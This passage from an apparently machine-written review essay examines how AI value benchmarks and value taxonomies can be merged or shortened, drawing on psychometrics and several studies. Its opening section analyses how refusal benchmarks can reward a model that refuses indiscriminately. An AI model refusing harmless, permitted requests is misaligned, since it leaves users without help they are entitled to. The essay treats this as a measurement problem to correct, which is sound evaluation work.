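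The reversal also made the combined score easier to estimate. With 25 questions chosen to suit each model, the estimated ranking correlated .96 with the ranking from all three full benchmarks, up from .79 before the reversal.

The reversed average is more coherent, but it measures strictness rather than safety, so a model that refused every request would get full marks. The original average penalises needless refusals, but not enough. If a model starts refusing indiscriminately, so that both refusal scores rise by 10 points and the OR-Bench-Hard score falls by 10, its average still rises by 3.3 points. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting distinct abilities separately and justifying the weights in any total.

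Across all eight benchmarks, a single factor explained only 47% of the variance between models, while three factors explained 77%. The researchers called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. A benchmark's description was a poor predictor of its factor, since the five benchmarks that test refusal of harmful requests were spread over all three.

However, merging benchmarks because they share one of these factors would be risky, since the factors also match the scoring methods. All four benchmarks in the strictness factor were scored by language models, and both in the contextual-harm factor were scored by a search for set phrases. The two in the truthfulness factor used neither method. The scoring methods may therefore explain some of the grouping. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that their factor names are not necessarily validated constructs.

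### Correlations that may not last

Two values may correlate in every current model and still separate in a later one. Navasardyan and Davtyan's audit of spatial benchmarks shows one way this could happen. ERQA, a test of reasoning for robots, correlated .73 with a test of spatial relations, but only .20 after they removed the part of each score that general capability predicted. The two pairs of tests they had merged still correlated at about .8 after this adjustment. Merging ERQA with the spatial relations test would have hidden differences between equally capable models.

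Even with general capability removed, the audit's evidence is observational and covers only models that exist today. Correlations that come from developers' shared training policies may disappear when those policies change. *Sibling Constructs* (Lawson and Robins, 2021), a guide for psychologists to constructs that overlap without being identical, lists ten criteria, one of which is whether researchers can experimentally change one construct without changing the other. The steering experiment would test this for caution and prudence.

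This objection applies to almost any pair of values, because nobody can rule out every future training method. It is a good reason to keep the separate scores on record and watch for models in which they diverge, but it can't be a reason never to merge scores. Suppose caution and prudence correlate at .95. If both scores are in standard deviations, the typical gap between them is √(2 × (1 − .95)), or about .32. A new model that is one standard deviation above average on caution and one below on prudence would get an exactly average merged score, even though its gap of 2 is about six times the typical one.

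Dropping one of the two benchmarks is riskier than averaging them. Nobody would see a gap between a model's scores on the two, and developers would have a reason to train only for the benchmark that remained.

### Values that require different things

Two values can also require different things even if models' scores on them always rise and fall together. Respect for a patient's wishes and concern for the patient's health usually support the same advice, but they conflict when a patient refuses life-saving treatment. Scores on benchmarks for the two values could correlate perfectly if neither benchmark includes such a case, or if both do but every developer has trained its models to defer to the patient. In the second case, the correlation would reflect the developers' shared policy, and a hospital would still need to know that the two values can conflict.

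Work psychologists often set a stricter standard. Bowling and colleagues give two requirements for a unique construct, and a distinct definition is only the first. This makes sense in a field where researchers can easily draw verbal distinctions that don't affect how anyone answers. But a psychological construct mainly has to describe and explain people, whereas a list of values for AI often also states how models ought to behave, and a distinction can still matter for stating that even if it explains nothing about current models.

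The objection therefore gives little reason to keep separate scores, but a strong reason to keep separate requirements. If two benchmarks include cases where the values conflict and still rank all models identically, a buyer learns nothing new from the second score about which model to choose. If the benchmarks leave those cases out, the evaluator should write them before deciding whether to merge.

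### Totals whose parts need not correlate

Some constructs are indexes, made by adding up parts. A newborn's Apgar score, for example, adds up ratings of heart rate, breathing and other signs. These don't have to correlate, because the score is meant to show whether the baby needs help, and trouble with any of them matters.

The Apgar score follows what psychometricians call a formative model, in which the observations determine the construct. Leaving breathing out would change what the score means. In a reflective model, the construct causes the observations, as a fever raises the readings on several thermometers. Those readings should agree, and a nurse can leave out one thermometer without changing what the others measure.

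Borsboom (2006) points out that principal component analysis is a formative model, meaning that each component is only a weighted sum of the scores. Researchers often interpret its results as if the model were reflective, with the components causing the scores. For example, personality researchers found five components in test scores and described them as biological tendencies that cause behaviour, which the analysis alone can't justify. Similarly, one large component in a set of value benchmarks is a useful summary, but it doesn't show that a single value inside the models produced the scores.

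An index can still count the same thing twice. In a newborn health score, heart rate and breathing both belong in the total because either can fail alone, even if they fail together in many babies. Pulses taken at the wrist and neck both measure heart rate, so counting both would give it too much weight. Two benchmarks for refusing harmful requests may duplicate each other in the same way in a safety index, while refusing harmful requests and protecting private data are more like separate parts that should both be counted.

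Calling a benchmark an index is also an easy way to excuse parts that turn out not to correlate. This defence is convincing only if the designers said in advance what the total is for, why each part belongs in it and how they chose the weights.

### Neighbours in a theory

A theory may also predict that two distinct constructs will correlate, in which case a correlation between them supports the theory. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, gives an example from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a leading account of human mental abilities. The theory treats reasoning and working memory as separate abilities that should correlate. If a model scored very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, there would be a problem with the theory or the benchmarks.

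Schwartz's circle makes the same kind of prediction about power and achievement. This is a weak defence against merging them, because one property with two names would also produce a high correlation. A prediction of where the two values differ would be a better defence. Suppose the circle has nine equal slices (conformity and tradition share one) and the correlation between two values is the cosine of the angle between them. Security is next to power and two steps from achievement, so it should correlate .77 with power but only .17 with achievement. If power and achievement were one property, both correlations would be the same. Similar correlations with security in a large and varied set of models would therefore be evidence for merging, however well the theory works in people.

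When a theory and its benchmarks conflict, it is often unclear which is wrong. Freiesleben thinks AI researchers should usually suspect the benchmarks first, because methods for validating them are still immature. If caution and prudence scores never differ, for instance, the prudence benchmark may lack items that reward taking a small risk. But if researchers always blame the benchmark, no evidence could ever count against a construct. Once several teams have written such items and still found no difference, anyone who wants to keep both constructs should have to explain why.

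### What makes two constructs the same?

People disagree about merging values partly because they disagree about what a construct is. Freiesleben compares three accounts, and each gives a different reason to merge two values.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network, a system of laws or regular relations that connects constructs to each other and to observations. On this account, two names refer to one construct if they have the same relations. Caution might predict more refusals and fewer risky actions, while prudence might predict both of these and better long-term planning. The correlation between caution and prudence is only one of their relations, so it can't show by itself that they are the same construct. Merging them means revising the theory, because it also removes the prediction about planning.

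The main difficulty is that a sparse network fits too many constructs. Timidity and caution both predict more refusals and fewer risky actions, so a network with only those two relations would merge them. Denny Borsboom makes this criticism of psychology, where few networks are detailed enough to pick out a single construct. Freiesleben replies that AI researchers can build richer ones, because giving another hundred tests to a model is much easier than giving them to a person. That would help, but the extra tests need to cover situations where the values should differ.

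Samuel Messick and Michael Kane instead ask whether the evidence supports how people interpret and use a score. Whether to merge two values then depends on the decision the scores will inform. A company that wants a chatbot to warn customers about household chemicals could combine caution and prudence if both scores predict good warnings. An investment firm should keep them apart if prudence predicts sound advice about risk and caution predicts only refusals to advise. This account suits people who have to choose a model, but Freiesleben objects that it does little to clarify what a complex construct is.

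The third account is causal. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Benchmarks for caution and prudence would then measure the same construct only if one attribute caused the differences in both sets of scores. Even a perfect correlation cannot establish this, since two distinct attributes could always vary together. If no attribute causes the differences in either set, neither benchmark measures a construct, and a merged score only summarises behaviour.

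Freiesleben considers the causal account too demanding for language models. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to have morality as an internal attribute, and researchers who study models' internals have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as particular places or addition. Experiments with value vectors are a step towards the evidence the causal account requires, but several different vectors can have the same effect on a model's output. Freiesleben therefore prefers the nomological account, which needs no claim about what exists inside the model. However, his argument concerns capabilities such as reasoning, and values have less developed nomological networks to start from.

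The accounts can also be combined, as some philosophers have proposed. Researchers can use a network to define caution and prudence, experiments to test whether both have the same cause, and the inferential account to decide which scores suit a particular purpose. None of the three accounts establishes how a model should respond to a patient who refuses treatment.

### Scores, names and norms

People can merge three different things: the scores in a report, the names of the constructs, and the norms, meaning the statements of how a model should behave. Each needs more justification than the one before:

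1. **Merge scores** if the measures agree closely after correction for noise, still agree among equally capable models, and support the same decision. Average the duplicates before combining them with anything else, keep the separate results, and stop merging if models appear in which they diverge. The parts of a deliberate index don't have to agree, but it should count each part only as often as its designers intended.
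2. **Merge names** only if the definitions also pick out the same behaviour in difficult cases, both constructs relate in the same way to other variables, and serious attempts to change one without the other have failed. A mistaken merger can transfer findings to the wrong construct. Lawson and Robins describe a 1996 paper that treated self-esteem and narcissism as interchangeable and used research mostly on narcissism to link high self-esteem with violence. The two correlate only in the .30s and .40s, and hostility towards others goes with more narcissism (.50) but less self-esteem (−.36).
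3. **Merge norms** only if the people responsible for them decide that the two never require different actions, or that any difference doesn't matter. Scores can inform that decision by revealing conflicts, but a correlation can't make it, because it describes what models do.

Refusal strictness shows why merging scores and merging norms should be separate decisions. An evaluator can combine HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the reverse-scored OR-Bench-Hard into one scale that describes how readily a model refuses. The developer still needs one norm against helping with harmful requests and another against refusing harmless ones, and a model can break either while its strictness score stays the same.

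## How could a shorter list of values be built?

Several research teams have tried to shorten a whole list of values at once instead of testing values pair by pair. Some teams group values whose names are close in meaning, while others group values whose scores rise and fall together. The two methods can produce quite different lists.

### The lexical approach

Psychologists have long used a method that does both, called the lexical approach. It assumes that if a difference between people matters in daily life, their language will have a word for it. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, describe its four usual steps. Researchers collect words for values, mostly from dictionaries, and remove synonyms, ambiguous words and words that few people use. They then ask people to rate themselves or others on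 the remaining words, and use factor analysis to find a few dimensions behind the ratings. The same approach, applied to personality words, led to the Big Five. Schwartz instead started with a theory and then wrote questionnaires to test it.

In 2024, Biedma and colleagues adapted the approach to language models in a project called ValueLex. They asked more than 30 models for the words that best represented their value systems, and reduced the answers to three dimensions: competence, character and integrity. Ye and colleagues found that the 745 collected words included nothing close to Schwartz's achievement, self-direction or hedonism. They also object that ValueLex treated values as related if models often listed them together. A model that has just written "integrity" may omit "honesty" as redundant, so two words for one property could look unrelated.

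### Five factors for language models

Ye and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the one behind the free-text scoring method and ValueLlama, built a longer pipeline:

1. They gathered text that models had produced in earlier projects, and had a language model break it into short statements, such as one about the importance of personal growth.
2. A second model named the values behind each statement. Together with the words from ValueLex, this gave 1,183 different names.
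3. Software compared the names by spelling and by embedding. If two were very similar, it kept the more frequent one, which left 123.
4. The researchers gave 33 models 21 different instructions each, and counted every combination as a separate subject, for a total of 693. Each subject answered 123 questions from users seeking advice, and ValueLlama scored the answers for all 123 values.
5. They used principal component analysis to reduce the scores to five factors, and dropped values that didn't clearly belong to any of them. Roughly 90 values remained.

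The last column below shows the Schwartz value that correlated most strongly with each factor, in either direction:

| Factor | Values | Examples | Cronbach's alpha | Closest Schwartz value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Responsibility | About 43 | Equity, empathy, honesty | .957 | Benevolence (.65) |
| Risk-Taking | 24 | Boldness, creativity, safety (reversed) | .919 | Security (−.78) |
| Rule-Following | 15 | Order, prudence, punctuality | .842 | Security (.62) |
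| Self-Competence | 6 | Confidence, achievement | .761 | Achievement (.66) |
| Rationality | 4 | Objectivity, logic | .722 | Universalism (.47) |

Social Responsibility has a high alpha mostly because it contains 43 values. Its alpha of .957 implies an average correlation of only about .34 between those values, lower than the average of about .39 among the four values in Rationality.

Some near-synonyms also remained after the third step. Rule-Following includes both "punctuality" and "timeliness", and both "legality" and "law-abiding behavior". Such pairs will almost certainly get similar scores, so a factor can form partly because the software left several words for the same thing. Ye and colleagues also had to choose the number of factors. The plot that researchers use to decide how many to keep levelled off at the fifth or sixth component, and they kept five because those were reliable.

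Risk-Taking may be a jangle, a new name for something Schwartz's list already covers. Besides its correlation with security, it correlated −.72 with conformity, .60 with self-direction and .58 with stimulation. This pattern closely resembles Schwartz's contrast between openness to change and conservation. Rationality is more likely to be something his list lacks, since none of his ten values correlated with it at .50 or more.

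### A better fit, but still a poor one

Ye and colleagues tested their five factors with a confirmatory factor analysis on data they had held back. The comparative fit index was .68, compared with .56 for Schwartz's four broad groups and .23 for his ten values. All three are well below the usual minimum of .90 or .95. The five factors had the worst root-mean-square error of approximation, at .12, compared with .10 for the four groups and .11 for the ten values. Lower is better on this index, and researchers usually want .08 or less.

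The comparison also favoured the new list. The researchers built the five factors from half of the scores and tested them on the other half. For Schwartz's theory, software assigned each new value name to the Schwartz value with the most similar wording. A name such as "evidence-based" does not clearly fit any of his ten values, so part of the .23 may reflect poor assignments.

The five factors predicted which of two models was safer with 87% accuracy, compared with 81% for the four groups and 74% for the ten values. But the reported spreads are wide (±9, ±15 and ±16 points), so the five factors' advantage is uncertain.

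A more basic question is whether one model under 21 instructions can count as 21 subjects. Ye and colleagues reason that the instructions cover a wide range of values, and that companies often give their chatbots roles. They also needed more subjects, because 33 models are far too few for an analysis of 123 values.

However, answers from the same model are not independent. For estimating an average, the effective number of subjects is

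effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where n is the number of subjects, m is the number from each model and ρ is the correlation between subjects from the same model. If ρ were .5, the 693 subjects would be worth 693 / (1 + 20 × .5), or 63. Estimates of factors have a similar problem, though the formula for them is more complicated.

The instructions may also have created the factors. The researchers gave 33 models the same 21 instructions. One just told the model to be a helpful assistant. The other 20 told it what to want, and 19 of those came from Schwartz's refined theory. A model told to want an exciting life will probably give bold, adventurous and thrill-seeking answers, so those three values will rise together regardless of how the model answers without the instruction. The researchers could check this by subtracting the average score for each instruction and repeating the analysis,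 but they don't report doing so.

### Thousands of values from real conversations

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, started from what Claude says to its users. They sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer depended more on judgment than on facts. Another copy of Claude read each conversation and labelled each value in the chatbot's replies with one to four words. For instance, if a user complained about a badly matched job and the chatbot suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". This produced 3,307 different labels.

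The researchers then used embeddings to group labels with similar meanings, and a language model described each group and removed overlapping descriptions. Repeating this gave 266 groups, then 26, and finally five domains: practical, epistemic (concerned with knowledge), social, protective and personal values. The researchers had set the number five in advance, so it isn't evidence that Claude has five basic kinds of value.

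Six reviewers checked the extraction on 80 conversations and accepted the labels in 98.8% of cases. They judged labels they could already see, which is easier than producing them independently. The study did not measure how well the reviewers agreed with each other. The labels may also describe the user's request. If someone asks for a prayer, "religious devotion" may fairly describe the text without being a priority of the model, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

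Grouping labels by meaning doesn't show which values Claude expresses in different situations. The list includes "technical excellence", "technical competence" and "technical precision", whose similar wording makes them good candidates for merging. But Claude might show precision mainly when checking code and excellence mainly when designing it.

A better test could start from Huang and colleagues' calculations of how strongly each value was associated with particular tasks. For example, "healthy boundaries" was unusually common in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. If two labels had the same associations across hundreds of tasks, that would be evidence of redundancy that doesn't depend only on their wording. It wouldn't show whether the values differ between models, because 91% of the conversations were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

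### Connecting existing theories

*VALUEFLOW* keeps existing lists and tries to connect them. It covers Schwartz's values, the moral foundations, three generations of human rights, and seven moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as gratitude and keeping promises. The researchers pooled texts that earlier projects had labelled with these values, duties and rights. Software sorted the texts into about 500 clusters by meaning, and a language model summarised each cluster in a sentence. After removing small clusters and duplicates, the researchers had 274 "anchors" shared by all four theories.

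The 274 anchors are situations rather than values. One example is stealing food to help a hungry person, which can involve compassion, property rights and a duty not to harm others. The anchors are still useful for comparing theories because they show which labels from different lists apply to the same situations.

The researchers then trained an embedding model on the labelled texts. It placed care (a moral foundation) close to beneficence (one of Ross's duties), and fairness close to justice and reciprocity, and kept most other values well apart. But the training pulled texts from the same branch of a theory together and pushed other texts away, so it produced much of this pattern by design. Fairness, justice and reciprocity were already on one branch. The link between care and beneficence is more informative because it crosses theories, but it is still evidence about language, not about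 how AI models behave.

*VALUEFLOW* also shows how much a value score can depend on the judge. Several language models rated how strongly texts supported or opposed each Schwartz value, from −10 to 10. In a second method, the models only compared texts with each other, and a statistical model turned the comparisons into scores:

| | Direct ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Average variance between judges | 12.6 | 2.1 |
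| Texts with scores of opposite signs | 48% | 29% |
| Average change after rewording the prompt | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with human labels on support or opposition | 82.5% | 86.8% |

Comparisons were more stable on every measure, although averaging may explain part of the gain, since each score pools several judgments. Opposite signs for 29% of the texts are still a serious problem for shortening a list by correlating scores, because a different judge could produce different correlations and therefore different groups. Ye and colleagues used a single scoring model throughout.

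*VALUEFLOW* calculates its comparison-based scores separately for each value, so a 6 for benevolence and a 4 for security don't show that a text favours benevolence over security. Its values also overlap somewhat, a tradeoff for giving them names that people can understand.

### Where the lists agree

The projects differ in what they grouped, so the lengths of their lists are hard to compare:

| List | Main groups | Source of the names | What the researchers grouped | Tests so far |
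|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueLex | 3 | Models' descriptions of their own values | Words that models listed together | No test of reliability or validity |
| Ye and colleagues | 5 | Text written by models | Scores of 693 combinations of model and instruction | Reliable factors; better comparative fit than Schwartz's values, but below usual standards |
| Huang and colleagues | 5, divided into 26 and then 266 | Claude's replies to users | Meanings of labels | Reviewers accepted the labels; no test of whether groups behave separately |
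| *VALUEFLOW* | 274 anchors across four theories | Existing collections of labelled texts | Meanings of texts | Scores matched 85.3% of people's comparisons; no test for redundant values |

All four lists include concern for other people in some form. Both five-group lists also have a group for reasoning and evidence, which Schwartz's ten values lack. Huang and colleagues found such values in few of the human frameworks they examined, and attribute their prominence in Claude's replies to its work as an assistant. Competence also appears as a dimension in ValueLex, as Self-Competence in another list, and among the practical values in Claude's replies.

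Honesty's place varies between lists. ValueLex has a whole dimension for integrity, but in another list honesty is a fairly weak member of Social Responsibility (a loading of .50), which also includes environmental sustainability. Risk-taking is a main factor in one list but not a main group in ValueLex or the Claude taxonomy.

The four projects also did not reach this agreement fully independently, because Ye and colleagues included the words from ValueLex in their collection, and all four projects used language models to name or summarise values. None of them measured every value by two different methods, so some of the groups may reflect how the researchers obtained the scores or labels.

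### A procedure for shortening a list

A more careful procedure would combine the strengths of these projects with the tests psychologists use. Suppose a pharmacy chain is choosing a chatbot to advise customers and starts with six value names: caution, prudence, benevolence, kindness, honesty and fairness. The numbers in this example are invented.

1. State what the scores are for. The pharmacy wants to compare chatbots that advise customers, so it doesn't need to measure love of adventure. A researcher studying how models differ in general might.
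2. Write a definition of each value, with a case just inside its boundary and one just outside. Caution includes warning a customer that two medicines interact, but not refusing every question that mentions a drug. Prudence includes recommending a vaccine despite its mild side effects.
3. Look for duplicates by wording, then have people read the closest pairs. Software finds similarities of .93 for the definitions of benevolence and kindness and .81 for caution and prudence. The readers can't think of a reply that would be benevolent but not kind, or the reverse, as the pharmacy has defined the words. Kindness therefore becomes another name for benevolence. The vaccine example separates caution from prudence, so both stay. Readers also need to watch for opposites, which embeddings easily mistake for synonyms.
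4. Measure each remaining value by two methods that don't share a format or a judge. The pharmacy tests 120 models with multiple-choice questions and with free replies that people rate. It could also use items like those of Han and colleagues, who chose replies by how well they tracked people's measured values. The two honesty scores correlate at only .24, because the multiple-choice questions test factual knowledge and the raters look for statements that contradict the chatbot's own beliefs. The pharmacy moves factual accuracy to a separate report on skills, renames the rest "sincerity" and writes new questions for it.
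5. Test the remaining pairs after correcting for noise and controlling for general capability, and include cases where the two values should lead to different replies. Caution and prudence still correlate at .91, even with questions like the vaccine example.
6. Keep a hierarchy. The pharmacy combines caution and prudence into one main score, "risk handling", but continues to publish both underneath.
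7. Repeat the tests on new models and in every language in which the chatbot will work. Among 40 newer models the correlation between caution and prudence is .88 in English but .64 in Spanish. The pharmacy first checks the translation. If that is sound, it reports the two scores separately in Spanish.

The table gives the results of steps 3 to 5, with the upper end of each 95% confidence interval in brackets:

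| Original name | Agreement between methods | Closest other value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | .82 | Prudence, .91 (.95) | Part of risk handling |
| Prudence | .76 | Caution, .91 (.95) | Part of risk handling |
| Benevolence | .71 | Fairness, .58 (.72) | Separate score |
| Kindness | Not measured | Benevolence, same meaning | Another name for benevolence |
| Honesty | .24 at first, .70 for sincerity | Benevolence, .41 (.57) | Separate score for sincerity |
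| Fairness | .74 | Benevolence, .58 (.72) | Separate score |

Six names have become four main scores, so each overlapping pair now makes up a quarter of a plain average instead of a third.

The order of the steps matters. If the pharmacy had correlated the scores first, it would have used an honesty score that mixed knowledge with sincerity.

The hierarchy in step 6 has some experimental support. *VALUEFLOW* prompted models to express caring and dependability, the two narrower values within benevolence, and found that the models' benevolence scores changed about as much as when the prompts named benevolence itself. This suggests that models can combine narrower values into the broader one, though it doesn't show that the two always go together.

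The procedure's main weakness is the amount of work it takes. Measuring five values with two methods each requires ten measures, and human raters would have to read replies from 120 models. A small team might do the first three steps for its whole list and do the remaining steps only for pairs of values that could change its decision.

### Identifiers for definitions

Careful definitions don't help much if the next team can't tell which one a benchmark follows. Psychology has the same problem. Peters and Crutzen (2024), in *Knowing What We're Talking About*, looked at five studies from one journal with "attitudes" in their titles and found that none defined the word. One measured how much people cared about their health, another whether they found public health rules oppressive, and a third whether they thought smoking was wise. When psychologists do define a construct, they tend to be brief.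 In a published list of 1,164 definitions, the median length was 15 words.

Peters and Crutzen propose that researchers publish a full specification of each construct, with a definition and instructions for building a measure, deciding whether an existing measure fits the definition, collecting qualitative evidence such as interviews, and coding that evidence. Each specification has a unique identifier. Anyone who disagrees with a specification can copy it, change it and publish the new version under a new identifier. In one of Peters and Crutzen's examples, the instructions for building a measure are almost 800 words long.

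They think competing definitions help a science improve, so they don't want everyone to agree on one. They think the harm comes from differences that nobody can see. They also warn against leaving all definitions to one central database, because whoever ran it would gain too much influence over how researchers think about the constructs.

In AI evaluation, this would let a company report a score for "honesty" together with an identifier for the definition it used. Readers who saw different identifiers on two scores would know that the word may mean different things, which would prevent many jingle fallacies. A shared identifier would show only that two teams aimed at the same construct, so they would still need to compare their scores.

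Identifiers would help much less with jangles. Two teams could publish separate specifications for caution and prudence without noticing that their tests coincide, and constructs could even multiply faster if new entries were easy to create. A record of tested overlaps would help, such as a note that two constructs correlated at .91 in a particular set of models. Peters and Crutzen also acknowledge that their software can't fully guarantee that every identifier is unique, and that no central register exists.

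### What a short list leaves out

A broad score can hide differences that matter in practice. Huang and colleagues found that "autonomy" took different forms in different settings. Patient autonomy concerns a person's right to make medical decisions, while team autonomy concerns how people organise their work. A chatbot could respect the first and ignore the second, and an overall autonomy score would not show the difference. Huang and colleagues kept the lower levels of their taxonomy so that such differences would stay visible.

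The loss is more serious when developers train models on broad scores. Ye and colleagues set a target for each of their five factors using data on which replies people preferred. The target for Risk-Taking was −1, the lowest possible value. But that factor also includes creativity (a loading of .61), scientific progress (.54), freedom of speech (.53) and autonomy (.50). A developer who trained a model towards that target to make it safer could also make it less creative. The researchers note that their method assumes a single target for everyone.

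Short lists can also hide cultural differences. Ye and colleagues worked only in English, and Huang and colleagues used English keywords to summarise conversations in every language. A value with no short English name could disappear before the grouping began. *VALUEFLOW* extends its framework to Chinese, Korean and Arabic and to a Buddhist value system.

Differences within countries matter too. *Do LLMs Have Values?* sorted respondents to the World Values Survey into five profiles and found that every country is a mixture of them in different proportions. People in the "Conventional Authority" profile score high on power and near zero on stimulation, while those in the "Dynamic Challenger" profile score high on both. If a short list combined power and stimulation into one score, the first group would look like a milder version of the second, even though both value power highly.
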